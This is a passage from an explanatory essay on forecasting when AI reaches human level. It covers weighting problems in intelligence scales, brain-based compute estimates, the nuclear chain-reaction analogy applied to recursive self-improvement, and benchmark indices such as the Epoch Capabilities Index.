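Both pictures assume that a mouse, a person and a machine can be placed on one line. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that they can't. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment. There are many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count. Two people can choose equally reasonable weights and get very different totals.

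Suppose a person scores 50 on each of two abilities, and a machine scores 90 and 20. With equal weights, the machine averages 55, which is above human level. If the machine's weaker ability counts double, its average falls to about 43, which is below human level. A claim that AI is some percentage of the way to human level depends on a similar choice of weights, which is usually unstated.

*Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* (Expertium, 2025) makes the same complaint. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could write code and speak dozens of languages, but when Expertium asked it for a text of exactly 269 words, it wrote 401. A commenter replied that OpenAI's o3 had just managed the same task. He expected AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years, in which case a single line would be a good enough summary.

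That reply works when machines are worse than people at everything or better at everything, because the overall ranking is then the same under any weights. When machines are better at some tasks and worse at others, the ranking depends on the weights. That period has already lasted decades, since computers have long been far better than people at arithmetic. A forecast can avoid the problem by naming a single task, or by predicting when AI will pass people on the last item of a fixed list.

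### Tasks that AI can't do yet

A trend can be extrapolated only for tasks on which AI has already made some progress. In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), published by Epoch AI, Ege Erdil accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. But he argues that AI's current abilities, and how fast they have been improving, tell us little about tasks it can't do at all, and that most of AI's future economic value will come from those tasks.

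His evidence is a series of forecasts that extrapolated from the AI of their day. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne expected computers to do well where a programmer could write down rules for every contingency. Deep learning then produced systems that learn without such rules. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do. It left out answering questions, understanding text, generating images, programming and mathematics, which were the abilities people talked about most by 2025.

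Erdil finds the same mistake in a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to raise economic output by only about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu starts with the 20% of American tasks, measured by wages, that language models could affect. He assumes that automating 23% of those tasks, or 4.6% of all tasks, would be profitable and would cut their costs by 15%. A 15% fall in cost is a productivity gain of 17.6%, and 17.6% of 4.6% is about 0.8%, close to Acemoglu's figure. But if new abilities raised the share of affected tasks from 20% to 60%, the result would triple even if nothing else changed.

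These examples show that a list of present abilities is a bad guide to future ones. They are weaker evidence against using the rate of change, because none of them measured a rate and extrapolated from it. Tests such as ARC-AGI-3 give better support for that part of Erdil's argument. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 stayed at or below 0.5% through the spring of 2026 and was above 60% by September.

#### An estimate from the human brain

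For tasks that AI can't yet do, Erdil starts from the fact that the brain does them. He lists four things that should be enough to build a system that matches it:

1. Computing power of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, his figure for the brain.
2. About 10²⁴ operations for training, because a 30-year-old has lived for roughly a billion (10⁹) seconds.
3. As much training data as a person takes in over a lifetime.
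4. A learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Erdil expects it to take up much less than 100 megabytes, a limit he bases on the size of the genome. He also expects that finding it takes far fewer than 10⁴⁵ operations, because the available energy would not have allowed evolution more.

He thinks AI developers already have everything except the algorithm for most tasks. Nobody knows how much computing it will take to find one. Erdil therefore spreads the probability evenly over every tenfold step between what people have used so far, probably 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations, and the limit of 10⁴⁵. He expects the total to grow a thousandfold by the end of the decade, which is three tenfold steps. If people have used 10ˢ operations so far, the chance of success by then is

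3 / (45 − s)

This is 20% for s = 30 and 16% for s = 26. Erdil halves the 20% in case his model is wrong, which gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He believes the true figure is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

The estimate is sensitive to numbers that nobody can check. The limit of 10⁴⁵ comes from physics and is only an upper bound on the operations evolution could have used. If 10³⁵ operations were enough, the chance with s = 30 would be 60%. Spreading the probability evenly reflects ignorance, not a finding about algorithms. The method also assumes that more computing steadily improves the odds of finding the right algorithm, although the missing idea might depend more on people's insight or on experiments that can't be hurried.

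### Water that is heating but not boiling

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, reached a similar view while trying to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, he writes that he doesn't think anyone can chart how impressive AI is and extend the line to the level required, because experts would fiercely dispute any definition of the vertical axis. He has often heard one researcher describe a new result as huge while another thought it minor.

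AI does not gain abilities in the order people do. Computers beat the world chess champion long before they could reliably tell cats from dogs. It would be convenient, he writes, if AI passed a fourth-grade science exam, then a fifth-grade one, and so on up to a doctorate and a Nobel Prize. Even human development would be hard to extrapolate for someone who had never seen it, because they couldn't tell from watching an eight-year-old that the child was a third of the way to starting a business.

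Karnofsky compares AI to a pan of water that has been heated from 21°C to 66°C. A chart of bubbles would still be flat at zero, but the water has covered 57% of the distance to 100°C, and someone with a thermometer can predict when it will boil. He would like to forecast AI in the same way, by tracking underlying quantities that change regularly, such as the size and cost of models. Ernest Rutherford and other early forecasters of nuclear energy also had to judge a technology before anyone had achieved the chain reaction it depended on.

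The analogy relies on knowing that water boils at 100°C. Nobody has seen human-level AI, so a forecaster can measure the equivalent of heat and still not know the boiling point. This is the best reply that people who prefer extrapolation can make, and Erdil concedes much of it when he says there is no trivial way to narrow down how much computing the search for an algorithm will need. A benchmark trend may be a poor measure of human-level AI, but other people can check its numbers and see within a year whether it has failed.

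Hanson's case for extrapolation also depends on progress coming from many small improvements rather than a few large ones ("lumpy" progress). In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says human-level AI is therefore unlikely to arrive without much warning, and he still puts it at least a century away. Progress in chess was fairly regular, which supports him on lumpiness. The largest jump that AI Impacts found, in 2008, was worth only four years of normal improvement. But small improvements can come quickly, so even perfectly smooth progress wouldn't show that human-level AI is a century away.

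## The analogy with early forecasts of nuclear energy

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, told a scientific meeting that anyone who hoped to get power from atoms was "talking moonshine". Nine years later a pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago sustained a nuclear chain reaction. Writers on AI often retell this as a warning about experts who call a technology impossible or distant. The physics behind the story is more useful than that warning, because it shows what Rutherford based his forecast on and which number he would have needed to correct it.

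### What Rutherford was talking about

The experiments behind his remark took place in his own laboratory, the Cavendish in Cambridge. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had built a machine that accelerated protons through 300,000 volts, as Physics Today's *splitting the atom* recounts. On 14 April 1932 they aimed it at lithium, and some of the protons split lithium nuclei into pairs of alpha particles (helium nuclei). Walton recalls in *Scintillating Days With Rutherford* that everyone had expected to need millions of volts, until a theorist's calculations suggested that far less would be enough.

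A proton accelerated through 300,000 volts carries 300,000 electronvolts of energy. The masses of the nuclei imply that splitting one lithium nucleus releases about 17.3 million electronvolts, or 58 times as much. But most protons lost their energy in the target without splitting anything. To break even, more than one proton in 58 would have had to split a nucleus, even if the machine wasted no energy. If one in a million did, the reactions would release about 0.006% of the energy the protons carried.

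Rutherford made this distinction himself. The Times of 12 September 1933 reported him as saying that these processes might yield much more energy than the proton supplied, but that on average nobody could expect to gain energy from them. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, reprints the report.

Running the machine harder would not have improved the energy return, because the alpha particles from one split didn't go on to split other nuclei. Twice as many protons gave twice as many splits but took twice as much energy. Rutherford was right about this process. In another version of the remark, he limited it to the means and knowledge of the day, which would make it a correct statement about 1933 and hardly a forecast.

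The press had already made the opposite mistake. In 1932 the newspaper Reynolds's announced that splitting the atom might multiply mankind's electrical power 160 times, according to New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest*. A multiple that large could make sense only for a proton that hits a nucleus. Reynolds's expected unlimited energy because it considered only the gain from a hit, whereas Rutherford averaged in the misses and expected none. Neither had a reason to ask whether one reaction could set off another.

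### From Szilard's idea to the Chicago pile

Later in 1933, in London, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a way that nuclear reactions could spread without a machine to drive them. A nucleus repels protons and alpha particles because they carry a positive charge, but neutrons have no charge and can get in easily. If a reaction started by one neutron released two, each of those could start another reaction. Szilard didn't know of any element that would behave this way, but he kept the idea secret because of its military uses.

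The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, describes how scientists discovered the missing fact. Enrico Fermi's team in Italy had been splitting uranium nuclei with neutrons since 1934, but believed they were making new, heavier elements. The German chemist Otto Hahn did not discover until December 1938 that the nuclei were breaking apart, a process called fission. Before then, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a neutron chain reaction. After the news got out, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it independently within about a week.

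The reaction could sustain itself only if fission released enough neutrons. On 22 April 1939, Joliot-Curie's team published a measurement showing that it did. Until then, even the best-informed physicists could only guess. Earlier that year, Fermi had told Szilard that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", and when asked what he meant, he said ten percent.

Fermi himself directed the construction of Chicago Pile-1, which contained 330 tonnes of graphite and about 46 tonnes of uranium and uranium dioxide. On 2 December 1942, before his team pulled out the control rod for the last time, he predicted that the radioactivity would climb without levelling off. According to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from the website of a book on AI risk by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes. Those 14 doublings amount to a 16,384-fold increase.

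### How k separates two outcomes

The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further fissions that one fission causes. If k is 0.5, a single fission causes half a fission on average, which causes a quarter, and so on. For any k below 1, the total is finite:

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

| k | Total fissions per starting fission | 1 divided by the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
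| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 0.9994 | about 1,667 | 0.0006 |
| 1 or more | No limit while k stays there | 0 |

The Cambridge experiments correspond to the first row, where each reaction needs its own proton, so there are never more reactions than protons supplied. At k = 1, the reaction sustains itself at a steady rate. Above 1, each generation of fissions is larger than the last, so the reaction grows without any further input.

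Chicago Pile-1 reached a k of only 1.0006. At that value, the reaction doubles in ln 2 / ln 1.0006, or about 1,156, generations. If this takes two minutes, one generation lasts about a tenth of a second. Most neutrons cause the next fission much sooner than that, but a small share emerge seconds late, which raises the average generation time. If every generation had lasted a thousandth of a second, the pile would have doubled every 1.2 seconds at the same k. Fermi's team knew about the late neutrons and knew that the reaction would stop depending on them if k rose by about another 0.65%. The reaction would then have grown too fast to control, so they didn't raise k any further.

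The table also shows that output gives some warning before the threshold, though most people would misread it. If each new layer of bricks raises a pile's k by 0.02, starting at 0.90, the total per starting fission goes from 10 to 12.5, 16.7, 25 and 50. Someone who draws a straight line through the first two values will expect 20 for the fifth layer and see no reason to worry about the sixth. Someone who knows the formula can divide 1 by each of the same measurements to get 0.10, 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02, and see that the next value is zero, which means the pile reaches the threshold at the sixth layer.

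### Yudkowsky's use of the case

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006) applies this history to AI in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter drafted that year and published by Oxford University Press in 2008. He cites Rutherford's "moonshine" remark and notes that splitting a handful of nuclei took hours or weeks of work at the time. He concludes that an AI could very suddenly become far more intelligent once it passes "some threshold of criticality".

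In this analogy, an improvement that an AI makes to AI corresponds to a fission. If each improvement leads to fewer than one further improvement on average, people have to keep supplying new ideas, and progress goes at their pace. If it leads to more than one, the improvements continue by themselves. Researchers could approach this threshold gradually, as Fermi's team did by adding bricks one layer at a time, and see little change until they passed it.

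Yudkowsky was writing about self-improving AI. Applying his argument to charts that compare AI benchmark scores with human performance is a reconstruction, which apparently nobody has published. In this version, a benchmark score is a kind of output, like the energy from Cockcroft and Walton's machine. If AI progress has a threshold, scores from below it don't show how fast AI will improve above it, and a forecaster who extrapolates from them will put human-level AI too far in the future.

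The reconstruction also gives a reason to doubt that the human line matters as much as it appears to on the charts. The threshold depends on how much AI contributes to AI research, and that contribution could exceed 1 in a system that is still worse than people at most other work. It could also stay below 1 even after a system beats people on every benchmark, if research depends on something the system can't supply, such as more computer chips.

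A sudden rise in scores, like the one on ARC-AGI-3, doesn't show that AI has passed a threshold like the one for a nuclear chain reaction, because steady improvement can produce the same jump on a percentage scale. A chain reaction in AI would have to show up in how fast ability improves, after allowing for the people, money and computing power used.

### How far the analogy holds

Katja Grace of AI Impacts thinks that people confuse two nuclear jumps. The first was in what the technology could do. Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that in 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. By 1945 the best explosive was 4,500 times as effective as TNT, and by 1960 it was 5 million times as effective. The second jump, the one in Yudkowsky's analogy, happens within a single nuclear pile, which does almost nothing until it reaches critical mass and then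 reacts very quickly.

Grace argues that the second jump doesn't explain the first. Older explosives also worked by chain reactions, but chemical ones. Nuclear weapons were so much stronger because a nuclear reaction releases far more energy than a chemical one, and no energy source falls between the two. She sees "no obvious analog in AI" for that. She also considers whether the need for a critical mass could have kept people from first building a series of weaker nuclear weapons. It could have done so for at most seven years, because nobody knew before the discovery of fission that concentrating uranium mattered. Even if weapons had improved gradually over those years, they would have made about a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

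This is a good objection to anyone who remembers only that nuclear weapons came suddenly and that AI is supposed to be similar. As Grace herself says, it doesn't undermine the comparison with the pile. But it shows that forecasting from the analogy requires knowing both k and how much there is to release. Physicists could calculate the energy in a kilogram of uranium before they built anything, but nobody can calculate how much improvement remains to be found in AI. A self-sustaining process might therefore take AI far beyond people or stop after a modest gain.

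A nuclear chain reaction can also stop early. According to Ord, a uranium bomb that relied on slow neutrons would fizzle because the heat would push the uranium apart before much of it had reacted. Its k would start above 1 and then fall below 1.

#### How much one famous forecast can prove

Michael Aird doubts that we can learn much from the case about expert forecasts in general. In *Failures in technology forecasting*, he reviews the examples that both Ord and Yudkowsky use. Ord writes in *The Precipice* that Szilard had his idea the very morning after Rutherford's speech. Historians still dispute the exact date, but the timing wasn't a coincidence, because the speech had annoyed Szilard into looking for a way to do what Rutherford thought impossible. Aird thinks this makes Rutherford's mistake less surprising. A commenter replied that it makes technology look even harder to predict, since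 Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to lead to the discovery.

Fermi's "remote possibility" looks much less foolish once we know that he meant ten percent. Someone who gives ten events a 10% chance each should see about one of them happen, so a single case can't show whether Fermi was a bad forecaster or a good one who met an unlikely outcome. Giving a forecast in words can mislead, though, because most people would take "remote" to mean much less than ten percent. The physicist Isidor Rabi, who was there, objected that he wouldn't call a ten percent chance of dying from pneumonia remote.

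Aird's strongest point is that Ord and Yudkowsky use the same few cases, and probably chose them because the experts were wrong. People who look for mistaken experts will find a few whether experts are usually right or usually wrong. The nuclear case shows that a leading expert can confidently say something will never happen and be proved wrong within ten years, but we can't infer from it how often this happens, or whether today's sceptics about AI are making the same mistake.

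#### Whether Rutherford meant it

The historian John G. Jenkin argues that Rutherford may not have believed what he said. According to *Advent calendar #23*, Jenkin thinks Rutherford knew that neutrons might open a way to nuclear energy and followed "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" the prospect of a terrible weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* gives this some support by reporting that Rutherford feared the release of nuclear energy before the world's peoples had learned to live in peace.

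Other evidence fits better with plain disbelief. Walton, who shared the 1951 Nobel Prize with Cockcroft, said in *Nobel Lecture* that Rutherford could not foresee the practical consequences even in his last lecture. The writer Graham Farmelo describes how Rutherford publicly dismissed H. G. Wells's atomic stories and kept up this attitude for some twenty years. James Chadwick discovered the neutron only in 1932, so for most of that time Rutherford can't have been concealing what neutrons could do. He could have worried about a weapon in general and still thought every known route to one was hopeless.

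If Jenkin is right, the speech didn't give Rutherford's real forecast, so it wasn't a failed forecast. Ord replies that people still couldn't trust the public statement of the leading authority. Aird accepts this only for subjects on which experts have a motive to hide their views. The arithmetic of k would have been the same whatever Rutherford believed.

### Why past output would have misled forecasters too

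People usually cite this story as a warning against scepticism, but it is equally a warning against extrapolating trends. Nuclear reactions gave no useful energy in 1932, 1935 or 1941, so a chart of yearly output would have stayed flat until the first reactor started up. Anyone extending that line would have reached Rutherford's conclusion, with more data to support it.

Extrapolating a trend from after the threshold would have been no more accurate. The pile's radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, which is as regular as any curve in AI. Another day at that rate would have added 720 doublings, multiplying the radioactivity by about 10²¹⁷. Fermi shut the pile down, but if he hadn't, heat or damage would have changed k long before the day was over.

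Forecasters would have been helped by k, which was available for three and a half years before the pile ran. It equals the number of neutrons that a fission releases multiplied by the share of them that cause another fission. If a fission releases 2.5 neutrons, at least 40% of them must cause another fission to sustain a chain reaction. From April 1939 physicists knew that there were enough neutrons to make this possible, but they didn't know whether they could build something that wasted few enough of them. They could study that with small piles and samples of graphite, well before any pile produced net energy.

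Even a well-understood reaction can have unexpected results. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb, assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in its fuel was inert. That lithium reacted too, and the explosion was three times as large as they had predicted.

### Measuring a similar quantity in AI

Yudkowsky (2013) later called the missing quantity the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. This is how much further improvement an AI gets from using its abilities to improve itself. Yudkowsky treats its size as an open question.

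In September 2026 nine economists published a first attempt to calculate when it would be large enough. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, study a loop in which more capable AI speeds up research, research makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms make AI more capable. An algorithm is twice as efficient if it needs half the computing power to train an equally capable model. The loop sustains an acceleration if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

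(gain in efficiency per gain in research effort) × (gain in research effort per gain in capability) × (gain in capability per gain in efficiency) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. The first quantity is about 1, because efficiency and research effort have each been growing roughly threefold a year. The third is about 6.5, so 1% more efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points. The second is almost unknown, so they calculate how large it would have to be. Since 1/6.5 is about 0.15, each extra ECI point would have to increase research effort by at least 15%.

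Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI saved engineers any time. In a 2026 survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, because 1.09¹⁶ is about 4.

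In the terms used for the pile, this gives a k of about 0.56. A one-point improvement in a model would lead, through better research, to another 0.56 points, then 0.32, and so on, with the gains shrinking toward zero. The total would be about 2.3 points, including the original one.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If AI had only doubled productivity, each point would be worth 4% and k would be about 0.28. Research also speeds up less than engineers do, because it needs computing power for experiments as well as people. Both corrections move AI further below the threshold.

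The averaging could also err in the other direction, by understating the value of the latest points. If all of the fourfold gain had come from the last 8 of the 16 points, each would have been worth 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect that each point is worth more now than before. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

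The result is best read as weak evidence that AI research was not yet sustaining its own acceleration on average between early 2025 and mid-2026. It is much less informative about the latest models, and it doesn't predict when AI will reach human level. Progress can be fast even when k is below 1, because AI companies keep adding staff and computing power from outside the loop. AI could therefore surpass people at a given range of work without a chain reaction.

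#### What else a forecaster would need to know

A value above 1 wouldn't give a date either because, as with the pile, the speed also depends on how long each round takes. If each round of AI improvement were 10% larger than the last, their size would double in about seven rounds. That would take three and a half years if each round took six months, or seven months if each took one month. In a paper on the mathematics of such feedback, Ord describes the length of a round, or generation time, as a neglected parameter. He shows that AI capability can't approach infinity at a particular date unless the generation time quickly approaches zero.

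The value could also fall again, as it does in a bomb that fizzles. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity. AI can make this code at most twice as efficient, after which the gains must come from somewhere else. Shortages of data or computing power for experiments could also end an acceleration.

The closest equivalent to counting neutrons would be an experiment inside an AI company. Researchers would do similar projects with an older or a newer model, assigned at random. The company would hold their computing budget fixed and measure how much more efficient their algorithms became. That would directly estimate the second quantity, and METR's note describes the effect of better models on algorithmic progress as the most uncertain relationship. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for such trials and for figures on how fast their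 algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Companies have published some figures on how their staff use AI, but almost none of those requested.

Such an experiment would still not show which abilities improve. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. A chain reaction needs only the narrow ones. Its effects would probably appear first in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, which makes up many benchmarks. AI could then quickly pass human scores on those benchmarks while improving much more slowly at work that is hard to check. A forecaster who relied on the scores would expect AI to match people across the whole range of jobs sooner than it would.

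## Indices that join many benchmarks into one trend

Forecasters can compare AI systems with earlier AI systems instead of with humans, but they need a scale that outlasts any single test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) builds one from the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Google DeepMind funded the work and employs two of the five authors. The other three work at Epoch AI, which uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Cunningham and colleagues use the ECI to estimate whether AI research sustains its own acceleration.

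The method comes from item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who sat different exams. It assigns each model one number for its capability and each benchmark one number for its difficulty, and assumes that the difference between the two determines the score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The expected score is 50% when the model's capability, C, equals the benchmark's difficulty, D. The slope, a, determines how sharply the score changes around that point. This is the same S-curve that a single benchmark follows, except that each model has the same value of C on every benchmark.

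Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1, and three successive models have capabilities of −1, 2 and 5:

| Capability (C) | Easy test (D = 0) | Hard test (D = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% |

Capability rises by 3 each time, but the score on the easy test rises by 61 points and then by 11, so progress seems to have nearly stopped. The gains on the hard test come in the reverse order, 11 points and then 61, so progress seems to have sped up sharply.

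### How shared models connect two tests

Now suppose the weakest model took only the easy test and the strongest took only the hard one. Their scores of 27% and 73% can't be compared directly, but the middle model took both tests and so links them. It scored 88% on the easy test, which puts it 2 units above that test's difficulty, and 12% on the hard test, which puts it 2 units below that one's. The hard test must therefore be 4 units harder, which places the weakest model at −1 and the strongest at 5 on the same scale.

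That calculation assumed both slopes were known. If the hard test's slope is unknown, a second model has to take both tests. Suppose the strongest model also takes the easy test. If it scores 99.3%, as the formula predicts, the hard test's estimated slope is 1. If a couple of bad questions lower its score to 98%, the estimated slope rises to about 1.6 and the model's estimated capability falls from 5 to 3.9. An error of about one percentage point near the ceiling can therefore badly distort the scale. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, this is why the index includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

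Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduced those scores. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. For example, adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

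The speed at which a benchmark saturates is a poor measure of progress because benchmarks differ in their estimated slopes. ARC-AGI-1 and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4 on Epoch AI's scale. But a model needs to gain about 13 points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI-1, and about 35 points to do so on WeirdML. If models improve by 14 points a year, that takes about eleven months on ARC-AGI-1 and two and a half years on WeirdML.

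### The index from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

The leading models' scores have risen by about 41 points in three and a half years. The scores for GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the scores for o1-mini to o3 from a later Epoch AI dataset, and the score for GPT-6 Astra from Epoch AI's September 2026 page on that model.

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
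| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (fixed) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. The method doesn't assume a straight line, since it uses only scores and not release dates or computing power. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the rate was about 16 points a year. In the last six months of that period, the records on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath Tier 4 rose sharply, but the index kept rising at about the same rate.

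Single steps in the table are much less reliable than the trend. The 90% interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro runs from 142.6 to 147.3 and overlaps with those of o1 and o3. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model has changed 17 times since GPT-4 lost the lead in early 2024, and the median leader held the lead for about seven weeks. At 14 points a year, seven weeks of progress is about 2 points, less than the width of a typical interval, so some of those changes may be noise.

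The index works best for comparing AI systems with one another. For example, Epoch AI needed no human baseline to calculate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

### Whether progress sped up in 2024

A forecast that extends the trend depends on how much past data it uses. Epoch AI estimates that the trend rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. A gain of 20 points would take two and a half years at the earlier rate and about one year and four months at the later one.

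Ho and colleagues found the same break in their data, with progress of 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 after it. They had also tested their method on simulated data. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of speed within two to three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the runs that contained none. If a forecaster starts out thinking that an acceleration is as likely as not, a positive result raises the probability only to 1 / (1 + 0.38), or 72%, even if the method never misses a real one. The real data fell just short of a positive result, because the increase was 1.95-fold and the threshold was 2.

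Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses a better test. It fits several kinds of curve to part of the data and checks how well each predicts the rest. Two straight lines always fit past data at least as well as one, because they allow the slope to change, so a close fit alone isn't evidence of acceleration. In Epoch AI's test, a pair of separate lines did best on three of the four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon (which rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete), and an index of mathematics benchmarks.

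This makes a real acceleration likely, though the three measures are less independent than they look. They cover many of the same models, and the ECI includes several mathematics benchmarks. Epoch AI also warns that the index is very uncertain before 2023, so the older rate is less reliable than the newer one.

Epoch AI links the faster pace to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and finds that models without this ability have improved by only 6 points a year since September 2024. The LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* objects that the faster trend began around February or March 2024, months before the first reasoning model came out, and that several models without reasoning also fit it. Forecasters who extend the faster rate will overestimate future progress if reasoning gave AI a one-time boost, but they will be using the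 right rate if the change came from something that is still growing.

AI companies have started to use such an index to look for acceleration in their own research. According to the website Globaia, METR published an assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 that relied partly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI and estimated that progress at the company had about doubled. The data included unreleased models, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

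### Whether one number is enough

The formula assumes that a single capability underlies all the scores. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) examined this assumption with a method that psychologists use on human intelligence tests. The method finds the single factor that explains the most variation in test-takers' scores. Among 19 models tested on five benchmarks, one factor explained 90% of the variation, compared with typically 40% to 60% in people.

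Part of that 90% exists because newer models are better at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the figure fell to 77%, which is still high, so the single number is a reasonable summary of the benchmarks models have taken so far.

The "fall" in Krakauer's title is a claim about recent models. On four benchmarks, the common factor explained 92% of the differences among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% in the following half-year, and 64% after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. If this continued, one number would describe AI less and less well. But the last figure comes from only four models. Krakauer also shuffled the scores at random to see how strong a factor chance would produce. In every group of models he could test this way, the results supported one common factor but not a second. He couldn't test the last period, and he calls the second factor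 suggestive.

Krakauer also argues that models trade some skills off against others, because seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks turn negative once he subtracts the common factor. Their average of −0.24 is weak evidence for this, since the subtraction would produce an average of about −0.25 whether or not any trade-off exists. All five benchmarks count almost equally towards the factor, so the remainders of each model's five scores must add up to about zero, which pushes the correlations between them below zero on average. The individual correlations are more interesting. MATH and GPQA Diamond still rise together after the subtraction, as do HumanEval and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. That fits a division between hard reasoning and routine execution.

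Ho and colleagues also found that models specialise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than their formula predicted, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, a test of recognising places in pictures. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who found a second factor in the same kind of data and named it "Claudiness", meaning good at programming but poor at vision and mathematics.

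They reply that they chose one number for simplicity, and that it predicts well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explains 81% of the variation on average. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, and acknowledges in its *FAQ* that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field.

That reply is good enough for ranking models but weaker for forecasting when AI will be able to do a whole job, because an index, like an average, can hide a weak ability. An index therefore tends to make such AI look nearer than it is.

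### What a point means

According to Epoch AI, only differences between models' ECI scores are meaningful, so a score of 150 means nothing by itself. In theory, a rise from 140 to 150 is as large as one from 100 to 110, and there is no highest possible score.

On each benchmark, one more index point multiplies the number of right answers per wrong answer by a fixed factor. The factor is about 1.23 on ARC-AGI-1, whose slope is 0.21, and about 1.08 on WeirdML. Epoch AI uses this relationship to translate an index value back into expected scores, so a model at 140 should get about 25% on ARC-AGI-1 and one at 150 about 72%. Ho and colleagues suggest using familiar models as reference points. On their scale, the gap between GPT-4 and o1-mini is about half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points also seemed to go with a doubling of METR's time horizon.

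These translations make the numbers easier to use, but they don't show that equal differences on an index reflect equal differences in capability. The distances between models depend on the choice of an S-curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it predicted held-out scores about as well as the S-curve did, so we can't tell from the scores which shape is right.

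This affects claims about speed more than claims about order. If another, equally reasonable scale counted each point above 135 as half a point, the models would stay in the same order, but a change from 8 to 15 points a year would become almost no change. The ECI can show that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5, and by how much on its own scale, but the claim that progress is "almost twice as fast" depends on accepting that scale.

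### Faults that the index takes over from its benchmarks

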